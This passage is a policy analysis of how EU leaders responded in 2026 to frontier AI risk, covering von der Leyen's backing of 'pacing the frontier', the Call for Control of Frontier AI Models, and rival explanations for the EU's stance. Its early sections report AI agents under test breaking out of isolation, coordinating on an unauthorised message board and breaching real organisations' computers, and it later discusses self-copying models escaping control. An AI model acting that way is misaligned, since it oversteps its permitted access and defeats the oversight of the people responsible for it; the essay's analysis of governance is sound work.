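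In September 2026, shortly after the summer's incidents, the Irish centre-right MEP Regina Doherty also asked the Commission in a written question whether it would propose an international protocol for incidents involving advanced AI. She wanted the issue on the agenda of the G7, the G20 and the OECD too, according to *الاتحاد الأوروبي يدعو لوضع قواعد عالمية للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an article on the Egyptian news site El Balad that relays Politico's reporting. Such a protocol would set out whom governments should warn and what they should do once a model had escaped. It would be worth having, but von der Leyen had already proposed similar reporting and alerts in 2023, and companies would still be free to build such a model.

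The Commission has usually answered requests for new limits by saying that existing law is enough. When four MEPs from von der Leyen's political family asked about an explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes, Virkkunen replied that existing legislation, starting with the EU's law on online platforms, was sufficient (Agence Europe, *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince*). Lawmakers still added a ban to the simplification law.

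That answer was defensible for deepfakes sold in Europe, where the Commission can fine the provider, but it doesn't work for an international prohibition. Virkkunen conceded this in September 2026, when she said global rules were needed because the duty to guard against loss of control applied only in the EU.

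## What did EU leaders ask for after the AI incidents of summer 2026?

Virkkunen asked for global rules after a summer in which AI agents under test broke into the computers of real organisations. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. The agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. Later that month, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed the breaches, which happened during badly configured tests. Agents from two companies had now broken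 into the computers of organisations that were never meant to be targets, and getting into someone else's computer is the first step of self-copying.

### Virkkunen's answer in August

On 25 August Virkkunen told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU considers loss of human control over AI one of the most serious security risks, according to Cakirtekin (2026) of Anadolu Agency. The EU's statement at the UN meeting in Geneva seven weeks earlier did not mention that risk. Virkkunen called safeguards "indispensable" because the technology was advancing so fast, though she said, "I wouldn't say I'm afraid of it."

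Her main remedy in August was the AI Act, which requires providers to keep assessing risks after a model goes on sale. She also wanted international cooperation, and argued that Europe helps set AI standards because companies abroad pay attention to its rules.

Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread without a treaty. A company that must meet a rule to sell in Europe often finds it cheaper to follow that rule everywhere. The effect should work fairly well for a frontier model, because a developer that tests a model for the European market has also tested it for everyone else. But the effect depends on the company wanting to sell that model in Europe, and it has little influence on experiments inside a foreign laboratory, which is where the summer's break-ins began. When Virkkunen said in September that global rules were needed, she in effect accepted that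 EU law's influence abroad wasn't enough.

### "To pace the frontier"

Von der Leyen gave her yearly State of the Union speech to the Parliament on 16 September. In 2025 she had used it to promise gigafactories, and the only danger from AI she had named was dependence on foreign technology. This time she described two others, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She said that models in development would allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and that Europe's adversaries would soon have them. She also warned about self-improving models, which can help to build more capable versions of themselves. If each model speeds up work on the next, people may not have time to test one generation before another replaces it. She saw the agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code as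 an early sign of worse to come.

She then said that the heads of the most advanced AI companies wanted to slow down work on such models and "pace the frontier". She concluded, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

The phrase came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* had appeared four days earlier. He wanted outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported his call for a slower pace.

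Reuters also reported that von der Leyen had backed calls for a "pause", but her own words don't go that far. Laboratories that pace themselves keep building more capable models, but more slowly, while a pause would stop them for a time. Neither is a prohibition, which would keep some kind of model forbidden no matter how slowly a company developed it. Still, she had never supported slowing AI down in her earlier major speeches on AI, and in Paris in February 2025 she had wanted Europe to accelerate.

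Heads of AI companies earn money from new models, so their warnings about the speed of AI development are more convincing than the same warnings from a rival industry. But a company that is ahead may also gain from a slowdown that keeps others behind it, and executives can change their minds when a competitor catches up. In *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute told Soares and Jahangir (2026) that she was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Von der Leyen could have made a firmer case from EU rules, because the EU's Code of Practice already lists models that create or improve other models among the causes of loss of control.

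#### What she offered to do

*State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission's summary of its president's speech, contains two commitments on frontier AI safety. The Commission would bring together the main laboratories to discuss how Europe could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", though the president gave no date for the meeting. The Commission would also keep working with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. In the speech, she named Canada and the UK as partners.

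This makes the Commission a supporter of whatever the companies choose to do. But a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to those that don't, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A binding rule would solve that problem, and so might an agreement between the companies, if they trusted one another to keep it. EU competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit technical development. The Commission could help by stating clearly that it wouldn't treat a genuine safety agreement as a cartel, an assurance that only competition authorities can give.

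Her argument about adversaries also creates a problem for her remedy. If American laboratories slow down, hostile governments can still train their own models. Soares and Jahangir note that US officials and some executives oppose slowing down because it could give China an advantage. An American slowdown would help to the extent that adversaries steal or imitate American models. Limiting the models they develop independently would require their agreement, but the partners she named were Canada and Britain.

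She was much firmer about children. In the same speech she announced a law that would keep children under 13 off social media and make platforms prove that their services are safe. The Commission could apply the same principle to frontier models by requiring developers to show that a model can't escape before they train or release it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute asked for something similar. He praised her directness but told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines" and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also thought it had no credible answer for what Europe will do if nobody can show that a system remains under meaningful human control.

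The two proposals differ partly for practical reasons. The EU can use its own laws to protect the millions of social media users in Europe, and most voters have seen the harm social media does. The Commission can keep a frontier AI model off the European market, but it can't stop the developer from training it in California.

Members of the Parliament gave the speech a mixed response, and the sceptics noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). They're right that Brussels can't set the pace alone, which is a reason to ask other governments for a binding agreement. In the speech, von der Leyen offered only talks with companies and technical work with allies.

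#### The economy stayed first

Von der Leyen still supported the competitiveness turn. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), she called reviving Europe's economy "our number one priority", credited the logic of her plan to Draghi and Letta, and said twelve simplification packages were saving companies around €17 billion a year. In the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026 Letter of intent* (2026), which she sent to the Parliament and the Irish government the same day, she named progress on AI as one of several "tipping points" and promised to continue to "simplify rules and cut burdens".

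Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails after the Commission had joined with the tech industry to deregulate. His criticism applies more to the rules on hiring software than to those on frontier models, which the simplification law barely changed. She could therefore ask for more caution with frontier models without contradicting anything she had done to the rules for them.

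A change in her economic argument could make it easier for the EU to accept limits on frontier AI. In 2025 she had called a European AI essential for independence. Now she said, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most value from it. She argued that Europe would profit by using AI in health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, where its companies hold good data. An EU that profits mainly from applications would lose little if the most dangerous models were never built.

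But she also wanted Europe to have its own AI capabilities, particularly for national security, and more computing power. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, also argued against leaving the frontier to others, because Europe needs technical depth to keep its advantage in applied AI and because working at the frontier builds the ability to evaluate AI systems. Enforcing a limit on frontier AI requires that ability too. A public testing centre with access to foreign models could supply some of it at much lower cost than building rival models.

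### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Five days later, on 21 September, von der Leyen signed a joint statement that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had launched. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries 22 names. The signatories observed that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and made three requests:

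1. Companies should develop open safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" by people who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing international bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

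#### Would the requests have stopped the summer's incidents?

The first request uses the word "mandatory" but is addressed to companies, which can't make testing mandatory for their competitors. Governments would have to do that. The AI Act already requires developers to test models sold in Europe, so the request would add most in countries without such a law.

Testing before release also comes too late for some of the dangers, including the summer's break-ins. A rule requiring every model to pass a test before deployment would not have protected against them unless it also specified how to isolate models during testing. A developer could fully comply with the request and still lose control of a self-copying model while testing it for that ability.

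Sharing incident reports would be more useful in that situation. If a model escaped from a laboratory in one country, governments elsewhere would need to know quickly what to look for and which computers to disconnect. Von der Leyen was returning to an idea from her 2023 speech at Bletchley, where she had suggested international reporting and alerts, but which she had left out of her main speeches on AI in 2025. The signatories set no deadline for reports and didn't define a serious incident. The EU could give them an example of both, since its Code of Practice already has deadlines.

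#### What happens when a threshold is crossed?

The third request is the most ambitious. For example, the new institution could choose as a threshold a model's ability to get its own weights past its developer's security. If a developer or an inspector found that a model had reached that threshold, the institution would confirm the result and call the member states together.

The leaders didn't say what the states would do then. They could order the developer to delete the model, demand better security, or just talk. By that time the model would exist and might already have escaped. The institution would alert the states to the model, whereas a red line would forbid the developer to build or release it.

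The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, can report a country to the UN Security Council for breaking its commitments, but this power depends on the country having made commitments first. Under the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, states would set up inspections and a forum for talks without first agreeing on what to forbid.

There is a good argument for building the institution first. With agreed tests and the right to inspect laboratories, it could later enforce a prohibition that would otherwise rest on trust. But governments could treat the institution as the goal and put off the prohibition, as they did with the thresholds they planned in Seoul in 2024 and never set in Paris.

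The leaders mentioned warnings that AI development could move faster than people's ability to manage the risks, but they didn't ask for a prohibition or a slowdown. Von der Leyen had supported pacing five days before. Perhaps some of the other signatories wouldn't have accepted it, or perhaps the organisers never proposed it.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the statement isn't binding, defines no thresholds and creates no agency. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed it, which may make the UN's members more likely to consider the idea of an institution.

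The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models nevertheless goes further than anything on frontier AI that the EU had joined since 2024. In February 2026 the EU had endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that didn't contain the word "risk". Seven months later the Commission's president asked for verification and capability thresholds, both of which a treaty on red lines would need. The red lines campaign had suggested that willing governments could begin with a joint statement that started treaty talks. Støre and Stubb produced a joint statement by willing governments, but it didn't start talks on prohibiting anything.

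#### Who signed, and for whom?

The signatories came from 20 countries and the Commission, and included the leaders of Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. No American, Chinese, British or French leader was on the first list. The American and Chinese absences matter most because nearly all the leading developers are from those two countries. The statement stayed open to other leaders, so some absentees, such as France's, may have signed later.

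The first signatories included leaders from eight of the EU's 27 member states: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Von der Leyen could sign for the Commission but not for the other 19 states. The eight have a little under 40% of the EU's population and fall well short of a qualified majority in the Council. A government that didn't sign in September might still vote in favour, so the signatures show a minimum level of support.

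The list of signatories suggests that governments that wanted lighter rules at home were about as willing as others to back control abroad, though the sample is small. Nine EU governments had supported delaying parts of the AI Act in 2025. Leaders from three of them (Germany, Denmark and Finland), or about 33%, signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at its launch, as did leaders from five of the other 18, or about 28%. Finland had also opposed adding new prohibitions to the simplification law, for fear of delay, before it helped to launch the Call.

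The list gives no evidence that supporting the delay made a government less likely to sign. But the numbers are tiny, and some governments may have wanted a delay without saying so. The statement also contains no prohibition, so we can't tell from it how these leaders would respond to one.

### Carrying on without Washington

Donald Trump had dismissed fears about AI's risk to human existence and opposed global regulation. On 29 September Virkkunen told a conference in Brussels that the EU would keep seeking an international agreement anyway, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am. She acknowledged the US government's worry about innovation but argued that well-designed rules help innovation by making people trust a technology. She said there were no international rules on the safety and security of AI, and that countries needed agreements on both. Meanwhile, the EU would keep enforcing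 its own law. She also wanted national AI safety bodies to work together more closely.

This was a more definite request than the EU had made in Geneva in July, when it asked other countries for evidence and cooperation. Virkkunen wanted agreements and was prepared to pursue them against the wishes of the country where most frontier developers are based. She didn't specify what they should contain. An agreement on safety could commit governments to share incident reports, recognise each other's tests or forbid self-copying models.

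Countries could share warnings and develop common tests under an agreement that didn't include the US. They could also refuse to let companies sell models in their markets unless inspectors had examined how the companies develop them. The EU can already keep a model off its own market, but a developer would find it harder to ignore a demand for inspections if Canada, Australia and Singapore made it together with the EU.

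Countries that made an agreement without the US couldn't inspect an American laboratory against the wishes of its owner and the US government, or stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Their agreement could therefore hinder developers who take large risks, but it wouldn't amount to a ban on the models that worry people most.

On 9 October Virkkunen maintained that Europe's own rules were good enough for very capable models. She could believe this and still want a global agreement if she meant that the EU has adequate rules and other countries have none. But her statement suggests she expected other countries to move toward the EU's existing duties on providers, which don't prohibit any capability.

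### Two meetings in Dublin

Ireland began chairing the Council's meetings in July 2026. Its prime minister, Micheál Martin, had signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, but the Irish government's AI summit in October was mainly about Europe's capacity to build and use AI. UA.News' *Dublin declaration on developing sovereign AI in the EU presented*, which relays a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, describes the summit's declaration as a set of political commitments. Participants promised to invest in infrastructure, fund European AI companies, and increase independence in computing and supply chains. Speakers also stressed the need for strict safety standards.

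UA.News explains the emphasis on infrastructure by noting that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the US about 75%, and that Mistral is the only European company close to the leading laboratories. Its account of the Dublin Declaration doesn't mention an international institution, capability thresholds or a prohibition. Virkkunen spoke at the summit about the AI Office's first requests for safety information from model providers. Protesters outside were concerned about job losses and the environmental damage from data centres.

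The leaders of all 27 member states met in the same city on 13 November for what The Brussels Times calls their first in-depth discussion of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned of profound risks to humanity, joined them to discuss AI's effects on society, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, spoke about competitiveness. Mensch said Europe had all the technology and talent to lead the race, and needed speed, money and close coordination between governments, according to an AFP report on Boursorama (2026).

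EU leaders responded more quickly to Mensch's request. Von der Leyen called for faster use of AI and estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment for "technological sovereignty". She promised a financing proposal for the next European Council at the end of November. Emmanuel Macron wrote afterward that there was no time to lose, and wanted European customers to give Europe's AI companies their first big contracts. He also planned to host technology founders in Paris on 2 December with the Dutch prime minister.

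The €500 billion is an estimate of what Europe needs to invest, and nobody has committed that sum. The Commission's plan for gigafactories was more definite: it now expected to build seven, with around €30 billion of investment, according to The Brussels Times. In early 2025 it had planned up to five, with a €20 billion fund. Putting more European money into training powerful models doesn't fit easily with von der Leyen's statement in September that Europe needn't develop the frontier itself.

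The leaders did discuss safety. European Council president António Costa said they had to "maximise the opportunities" of AI and "control its risks". The Greek technology site Infocom (2026) reports that he wanted the EU to use its experience with the AI Act to help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The leaders also discussed fundamental rights, children, elections, the concentration of market power and cybersecurity. Infocom doesn't list loss of control among the topics, but Hinton may well have raised it, since he is known for warning about it and the leaders talked about cooperation on the safety of advanced systems.

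Estonia and Finland, whose leaders had both signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, made the most specific proposal on safety. They asked for a common EU system to "respond to serious incidents" involving AI, Boursorama reports. The Estonian prime minister, Kristen Michal, also told AFP before the meeting that Europe had to invest in AI and not shrink from it.

An incident-response system would fill a gap. If a model copied itself onto servers in several member states, someone would have to find the copies, persuade hosting companies to shut them down, and get technical help from the developer. National cybersecurity agencies would each handle part of this, and the AI Office would deal with the developer. A shared plan, practised in advance, would save time when hours might matter. The EU could also set up such a system without American agreement.

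The same system would be of limited use against a model that had already spread widely, because the model would survive if the system missed a single copy. Governments that plan for an escape also have good reason to try to prevent one, so the Estonian and Finnish request could lead to support for a ban on self-copying models. Neither government is reported to have asked for such a ban in Dublin.

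AFP reported that nobody had expected major decisions from the informal meeting. The leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium. The red lines campaign had asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026.

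## How much of the EU's position does the competitiveness turn explain?

After September 2024, EU leaders said much less about severe danger from AI, and the EU has never asked for a ban on a frontier capability. The competitiveness turn could explain both facts, one of them or neither. There are three rival explanations, and they lead to different predictions about when the EU would change, which rules it would cut, which governments would resist limits, and what leaders would say in the autumn of 2026.

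### Four explanations

On the **retreat** explanation, the turn itself made the EU less willing to support limits. Leaders who keep telling voters that rules slow growth will find it awkward to propose a global one, and the Commission has money at stake because it helps pay for gigafactories. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory and Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe have criticised the Commission's deregulation. They were writing about EU law, so extending their criticism to a treaty is an inference.

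According to the **paperwork** explanation, the turn dealt with ordinary business rules and left frontier safety alone. Some people who worry about AI risk took this view as soon as Draghi's report came out. They reasoned that safety-relevant rules cost a frontier developer very little, so cutting red tape might even be good. Others agreed with most of Draghi's diagnosis but feared for frontier regulation worldwide. Virkkunen takes the official position that the EU has simplified its law and is still well equipped for very capable models.

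According to the **never-asked** explanation, the EU had no position on banning capabilities for the turn to weaken. France, Germany and Italy stated the principle behind this in a joint paper of November 2023, writing that the AI Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such" (quoted by TechInformed). Someone who accepts that principle can support bans on harmful uses without seeing a reason to forbid a model because of what it can do.

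The **dependence** explanation is that the EU asks for no more than the US will tolerate, because the US government can impose tariffs or cut off technology. Companies from outside the EU supply more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to a Commission figure cited in TAG24's *EU should side with Washington in "AI war" with China*. Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, has described this weakness as a reason for partnership, saying in June 2026 that Europe was too far behind to "catch up on its own" but could do it with the US.

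| Explanation | When the EU changes | Which rules it cuts | Which governments resist limits | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | After September 2024 | Rules on frontier models as well as on hiring software | Those that wanted lighter rules at home | Leaders stay quiet about frontier danger |
| Paperwork | Business rules get lighter, but the message on frontier safety stays the same | Only rules on ordinary business | No link with views on domestic rules | Leaders support frontier safety and keep simplifying |
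| Never asked | No change on bans at any date | No prediction | Nearly all, when the limit is a capability ban | Leaders ask for testing and control, but no ban |
| Dependence | After the US government changed in January 2025 | Rules that cost American companies most | Those that rely most on the US | Leaders stay close to Washington's position |

### The dispute of 2023

The argument that strict AI rules would deprive Europe of its own champions predates the competitiveness turn. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models. By November negotiators were working on a tiered version, with stricter duties for more powerful models, but Germany, France and Italy then opposed it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes their change of position to pressure from their domestic AI companies.

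The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation" instead. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that companies could choose whether to sign up to the rules, which would then bind them, but nobody would punish violations at first. Developers would also have to write "model cards" with information about each model. According to Fortune (2023), the law's stricter rules would have covered ChatGPT, the application, but not GPT-4, the model underneath it. Such rules would not have covered a model that copies itself during a laboratory test, because there is no application to regulate at that point.

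Two young companies played a large part in this, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which draws on research by two other lobbying watchdogs. One was the French developer Mistral, which was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees. Its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after its founding, and Macron invited it and other start-ups to dinner at the Elysée Palace. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, was a former French secretary of state for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, he said that "we need more regulation", even if Europe's rules ended up different from America's. A year later he helped to start an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

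Germany's Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers that one of the watchdogs obtained, it argued that the law should regulate applications, not models, an argument the German government took up.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, so it had reason to look for it here, and Mistral denied lobbying to block the rules. Meetings don't prove influence, since ministers may have wanted a national champion without anyone asking them. But there is fairly direct evidence of influence, at least in France. Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, one of the founders at the Elysée dinner, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next.

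The three governments got part of what they wanted. In the December deal, negotiators dropped most of the binding duties the Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights, and left ordinary general-purpose models with little more than transparency rules. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable for us". Corporate Europe Observatory counts this as a victory for the lobbyists. For anyone who worries mainly about catastrophe, the victory was smaller, because binding duties survived for models above the computation threshold. The group says GPT-4 was the only model above it at the time, so the compromise spared European developers and kept the rules that cover self-copying.

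Ten months before Draghi published his report, the governments of the EU's three largest countries were willing to give up binding rules on models to protect a young industry. This is a problem for the retreat explanation if its supporters date the change to September 2024. They could plausibly answer that the turn began in national capitals before it reached the Commission. But in that case, the EU before the turn was a less reliable supporter of limits than their explanation requires.

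### Why did EU leaders go quiet in 2025?

Von der Leyen cited the danger of extinction from AI in 2023 but named no dangers in Paris in February 2025. This change is hard to explain if the Commission only wanted to reduce paperwork, because simplifying business rules gave it no reason to stop talking about catastrophe.

The retreat and dependence explanations both fit. The Commission made competitiveness its main economic aim in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office, so the date of the silence doesn't show which explanation is right.

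The State of the Union speech of September 2025 is better evidence. In August, according to TechSpot, Trump had threatened tariffs and export restrictions against countries whose taxes or laws target American technology companies. Days before the speech, he threatened to retaliate for a European fine on Google. Von der Leyen responded by telling the Parliament that "Europe will always decide for itself" on environmental and digital rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *EU defends tech rules as Trump threatens retaliation*. She said nothing in the speech about AI escaping control. Fear of Washington is a poor explanation for that omission, since she defended the laws Trump was complaining about. The competitiveness turn is a better one, because she presented AI almost entirely as something Europe had to build.

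### The American order of June 2026

The dependence explanation has much better evidence from the following summer. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Americans therefore lost access too, although Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported that the company had cut off only users outside the US.

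The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the software flaws the model had found were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, the stronger of the two at cybersecurity, had already returned to around 100 American organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), while foreign partners had to wait.

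France's research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned during the suspension that such a "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics and the sciences. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) adds that Anthropic agreed to coordinate the release of its future models with the US government. If so, the US government now has a regular say in which models Europeans can use.

The EU mostly complained about being left out. The Commission accepted that the models raised "serious cybersecurity concerns", but its spokesman said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Virkkunen said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, and the EU asked for cooperation on frontier AI (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

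The EU's statement in Geneva, delivered less than a week after Fable 5 came back, left out loss of control. Fear of annoying Washington would explain that omission about as well as the competitiveness turn does, and no public document shows which explanation is right. But the order can't have started the EU's silence on loss of control, because by then it had lasted almost a year and a half.

Supporters of a red line can also take some encouragement from the order. The government had authority over the developer, and its letter, which arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, took two frontier models off the market in an evening. A government can therefore enforce a limit on a known company in its own country when it wants to. The EU has no such power over a model in an American data centre. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that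 is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and this objection would apply to a European ban too. An agreed prohibition with agreed tests would come closer to that standard than the order did.

### Did American pressure decide which rules the EU cut?

American officials pressed the EU on its rules throughout 2026, Puzder most persistently. In March he said that Europe needed American AI hardware and so couldn't "over-regulate", keep changing the rules and fine companies enormous sums, according to Infobae's *El embajador de EEUU en la UE insta a Europa* (2026). CursDeGuvernare's *Ambasadorul SUA avertizează UE cu privire la ”represalii devastatoare* reports that in October he warned of "devastating" retaliation if Brussels restricted American technology companies. He also urged Europe to give up its habit of trying to stop things, because the West was in a race with China.

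The Trump administration made its most direct attack on AI rules in September, when Michael Kratsios launched the "Carolina Principles" at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina. The principles urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. At the same meeting, Virkkunen replied that the differences between the EU and US systems were "not so big when we look at it in practice", because Americans get similar protections through court cases and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). The day before the launch, the Commission had placed ChatGPT under the stricter part of the EU's law on online platforms.

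The simplification law left the duties on models with systemic risk alone. If this pressure had decided what the EU cut, those duties should have gone first, because most of the companies they cover are American. The law mainly delayed the high-risk rules, which European manufacturers had complained about. The US government had also pressed for a delay in 2025, so it got something it wanted. But in November Puzder said that simplification wasn't enough and that Europe needed to deregulate, according to Infobae's *EEUU acusa a la UE de regular la actividad de empresas estadounidenses* (2026).

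American pressure on the frontier duties may simply have been weak. Most of the complaints were about fines, platform laws, satellites, and environmental and human rights reporting. *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules* (Wälde, 2026) describes a threat in August over the reporting requirements. The EU has probably not yet had to choose between its frontier rules and its trade with the US. Puzder's complaint in November suggests how that choice might arise. He told Europeans to regulate as much as they liked at home, but called it "unacceptable" to regulate what American companies do in America. His examples came from supply chains and satellite launches, but sending European inspectors into a Californian AI laboratory would be a far clearer case of such regulation.

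The paperwork explanation predicts the cuts best, since the EU lightened the duties on hiring software and kept those on frontier models. But the retreat explanation predicts the same cuts if the Commission cared only about European companies. Such a Commission would also have relieved manufacturers and left the frontier duties in place, because those duties mostly burden foreign companies. The simplification law doesn't show whether the EU kept the frontier duties out of concern for safety or because cutting them would have helped few European companies.

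If more European companies trained models above the threshold, the duties would survive under the paperwork explanation, but under the selfish explanation those companies' governments would try to weaken them. The 2023 dispute is the closest test so far, and it favours the selfish explanation. When France and Germany thought that model rules would hurt Mistral and Aleph Alpha, they tried to replace the rules with codes of conduct. Mistral's later decision to sign the Code of Practice is some evidence for the paperwork explanation.

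### Does building a frontier industry make a ban less attractive?

A government that builds its own frontier industry gains a reason to oppose bans, and the events of 2023 suggest that this can happen very early in the industry's development. Neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha was a large employer or taxpayer, but the hope that they might become national champions was enough to give their governments that reason.

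A good reply is that a country behind in a race gains from limits on the leaders. If UA.News is right that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the US about 75%, a ban on training some dangerous kind of model would constrain American companies far more than European ones. Europe would give up little and would be safer from models it doesn't control and couldn't recall.

How much Europe gains depends on the limit. A freeze on all training above today's level would protect Europe from future dangers but might also make the American lead permanent. European hospitals and manufacturers that buy American models would have to wait longer for better ones. A ban on self-copying would neither lock in that lead nor delay better models, because companies could keep improving their models in every other way. Europe has little to gain or lose commercially from such a ban, so its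 interest in it is mostly safety.

A government that defends limits as a way to slow down the leaders in AI will also find it harder to get them to agree. Puzder said in October that making the US less competitive would not be a legitimate goal and would not make European companies more competitive. He was talking about restrictions on American suppliers, but American officials could say the same of a treaty. European governments would do better to propose a rule they would also accept for Mistral.

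Whether Europe sees itself as a future leader or as a customer therefore matters a great deal. In April 2026 the AI Office held the first meeting of its Expert Forum on Frontier AI, whose members include developers, investors, academics and government officials. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises advice from over 100 experts. They thought the next one to two years could decide whether Europe reaches a position of strength, and named computing infrastructure and the energy to run it as the most urgent needs. They considered models behind the frontier an imperfect substitute for the best ones. These experts want Europe to be among the leaders, or at least to have assured access to what the leaders make.

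The Commission's summary contains no proposal to limit what anyone builds. This omission isn't strong evidence of hostility to limits, because the AI Office had asked the experts about competitiveness, sovereignty and security, and their report isn't the Commission's official position. The experts also saw "substantial leverage" in the size of Europe's market, its regulatory strength, its industry and its lead in some parts of the AI supply chain, which counts against the idea that Europe is helpless.

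The forum wanted the EU to use its leverage to secure access to frontier models. The EU could also use that leverage to ask for inspections or a prohibition, but it may not be able to get both access and limits. If European negotiators offer an American developer easy entry to their market in return for guaranteed access to its next model, they have less to offer in return for a promise not to build some models. The forum's recommendations could therefore make the EU a weaker advocate of limits even if nobody in Brussels opposes them.

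### Which governments resisted?

If the retreat explanation is right, governments that wanted lighter rules at home should also have resisted control abroad. The signatures on the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models don't show this pattern. Governments that had supported delaying parts of the AI Act were about as likely to sign as other governments.

The argument about national industry explains a little more. Germany, France and Italy all fought the model rules in 2023, but of their leaders only Germany's signed the Call at its launch. France has the most to protect, because it has Mistral, and Germany now has less than it once hoped for. But Italy has no such company and still didn't sign, and with only three countries, one exception is enough to undermine the pattern. Macron had also asked in June for better regulation of frontier models.

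The record fits the dependence explanation less well. Estonia, Latvia and Finland all border Russia and have more reason than most to stay on good terms with Washington, yet all three signed. Signing was fairly safe because the text forbade nothing and didn't single out the US. A treaty requiring inspections of American laboratories would test their independence more.

If the never-asked explanation is right, nearly every government would resist a capability ban. No EU government is on record proposing one, whether or not it wanted to delay the AI Act. But no government has had to vote on one, so we don't know how many would resist and how many have never considered it.

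### The autumn of 2026

Von der Leyen's support for "pacing the frontier" in September is the best evidence against a lasting retreat, though she still called the economy her first priority in the same speech. The paperwork explanation predicted both, but it also predicted that she would have talked about frontier danger in 2025, and she didn't. The record makes more sense if the turn pushed the subject out of her speeches and the summer's incidents brought it back. On that view, the turn changed what EU leaders paid attention to without making them oppose control.

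The dependence explanation fits poorly with what leaders said. They called for global agreements and for exploring an international institution while Trump's government was rejecting both. In October another Commission vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, said in an interview that AI needed global cooperation and governance, which should cover social changes as well as model security, according to Cotidianul's *Roxana Mînzatu, interviu în WSJ*. The same article reports that the US had rejected any role for international institutions in governing AI.

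Dependence may still have limited what these leaders asked for. None of them proposed a prohibition, perhaps because they thought Washington would never accept one. It is equally plausible that they were continuing a European habit of regulating how people use AI and how companies manage its risks.

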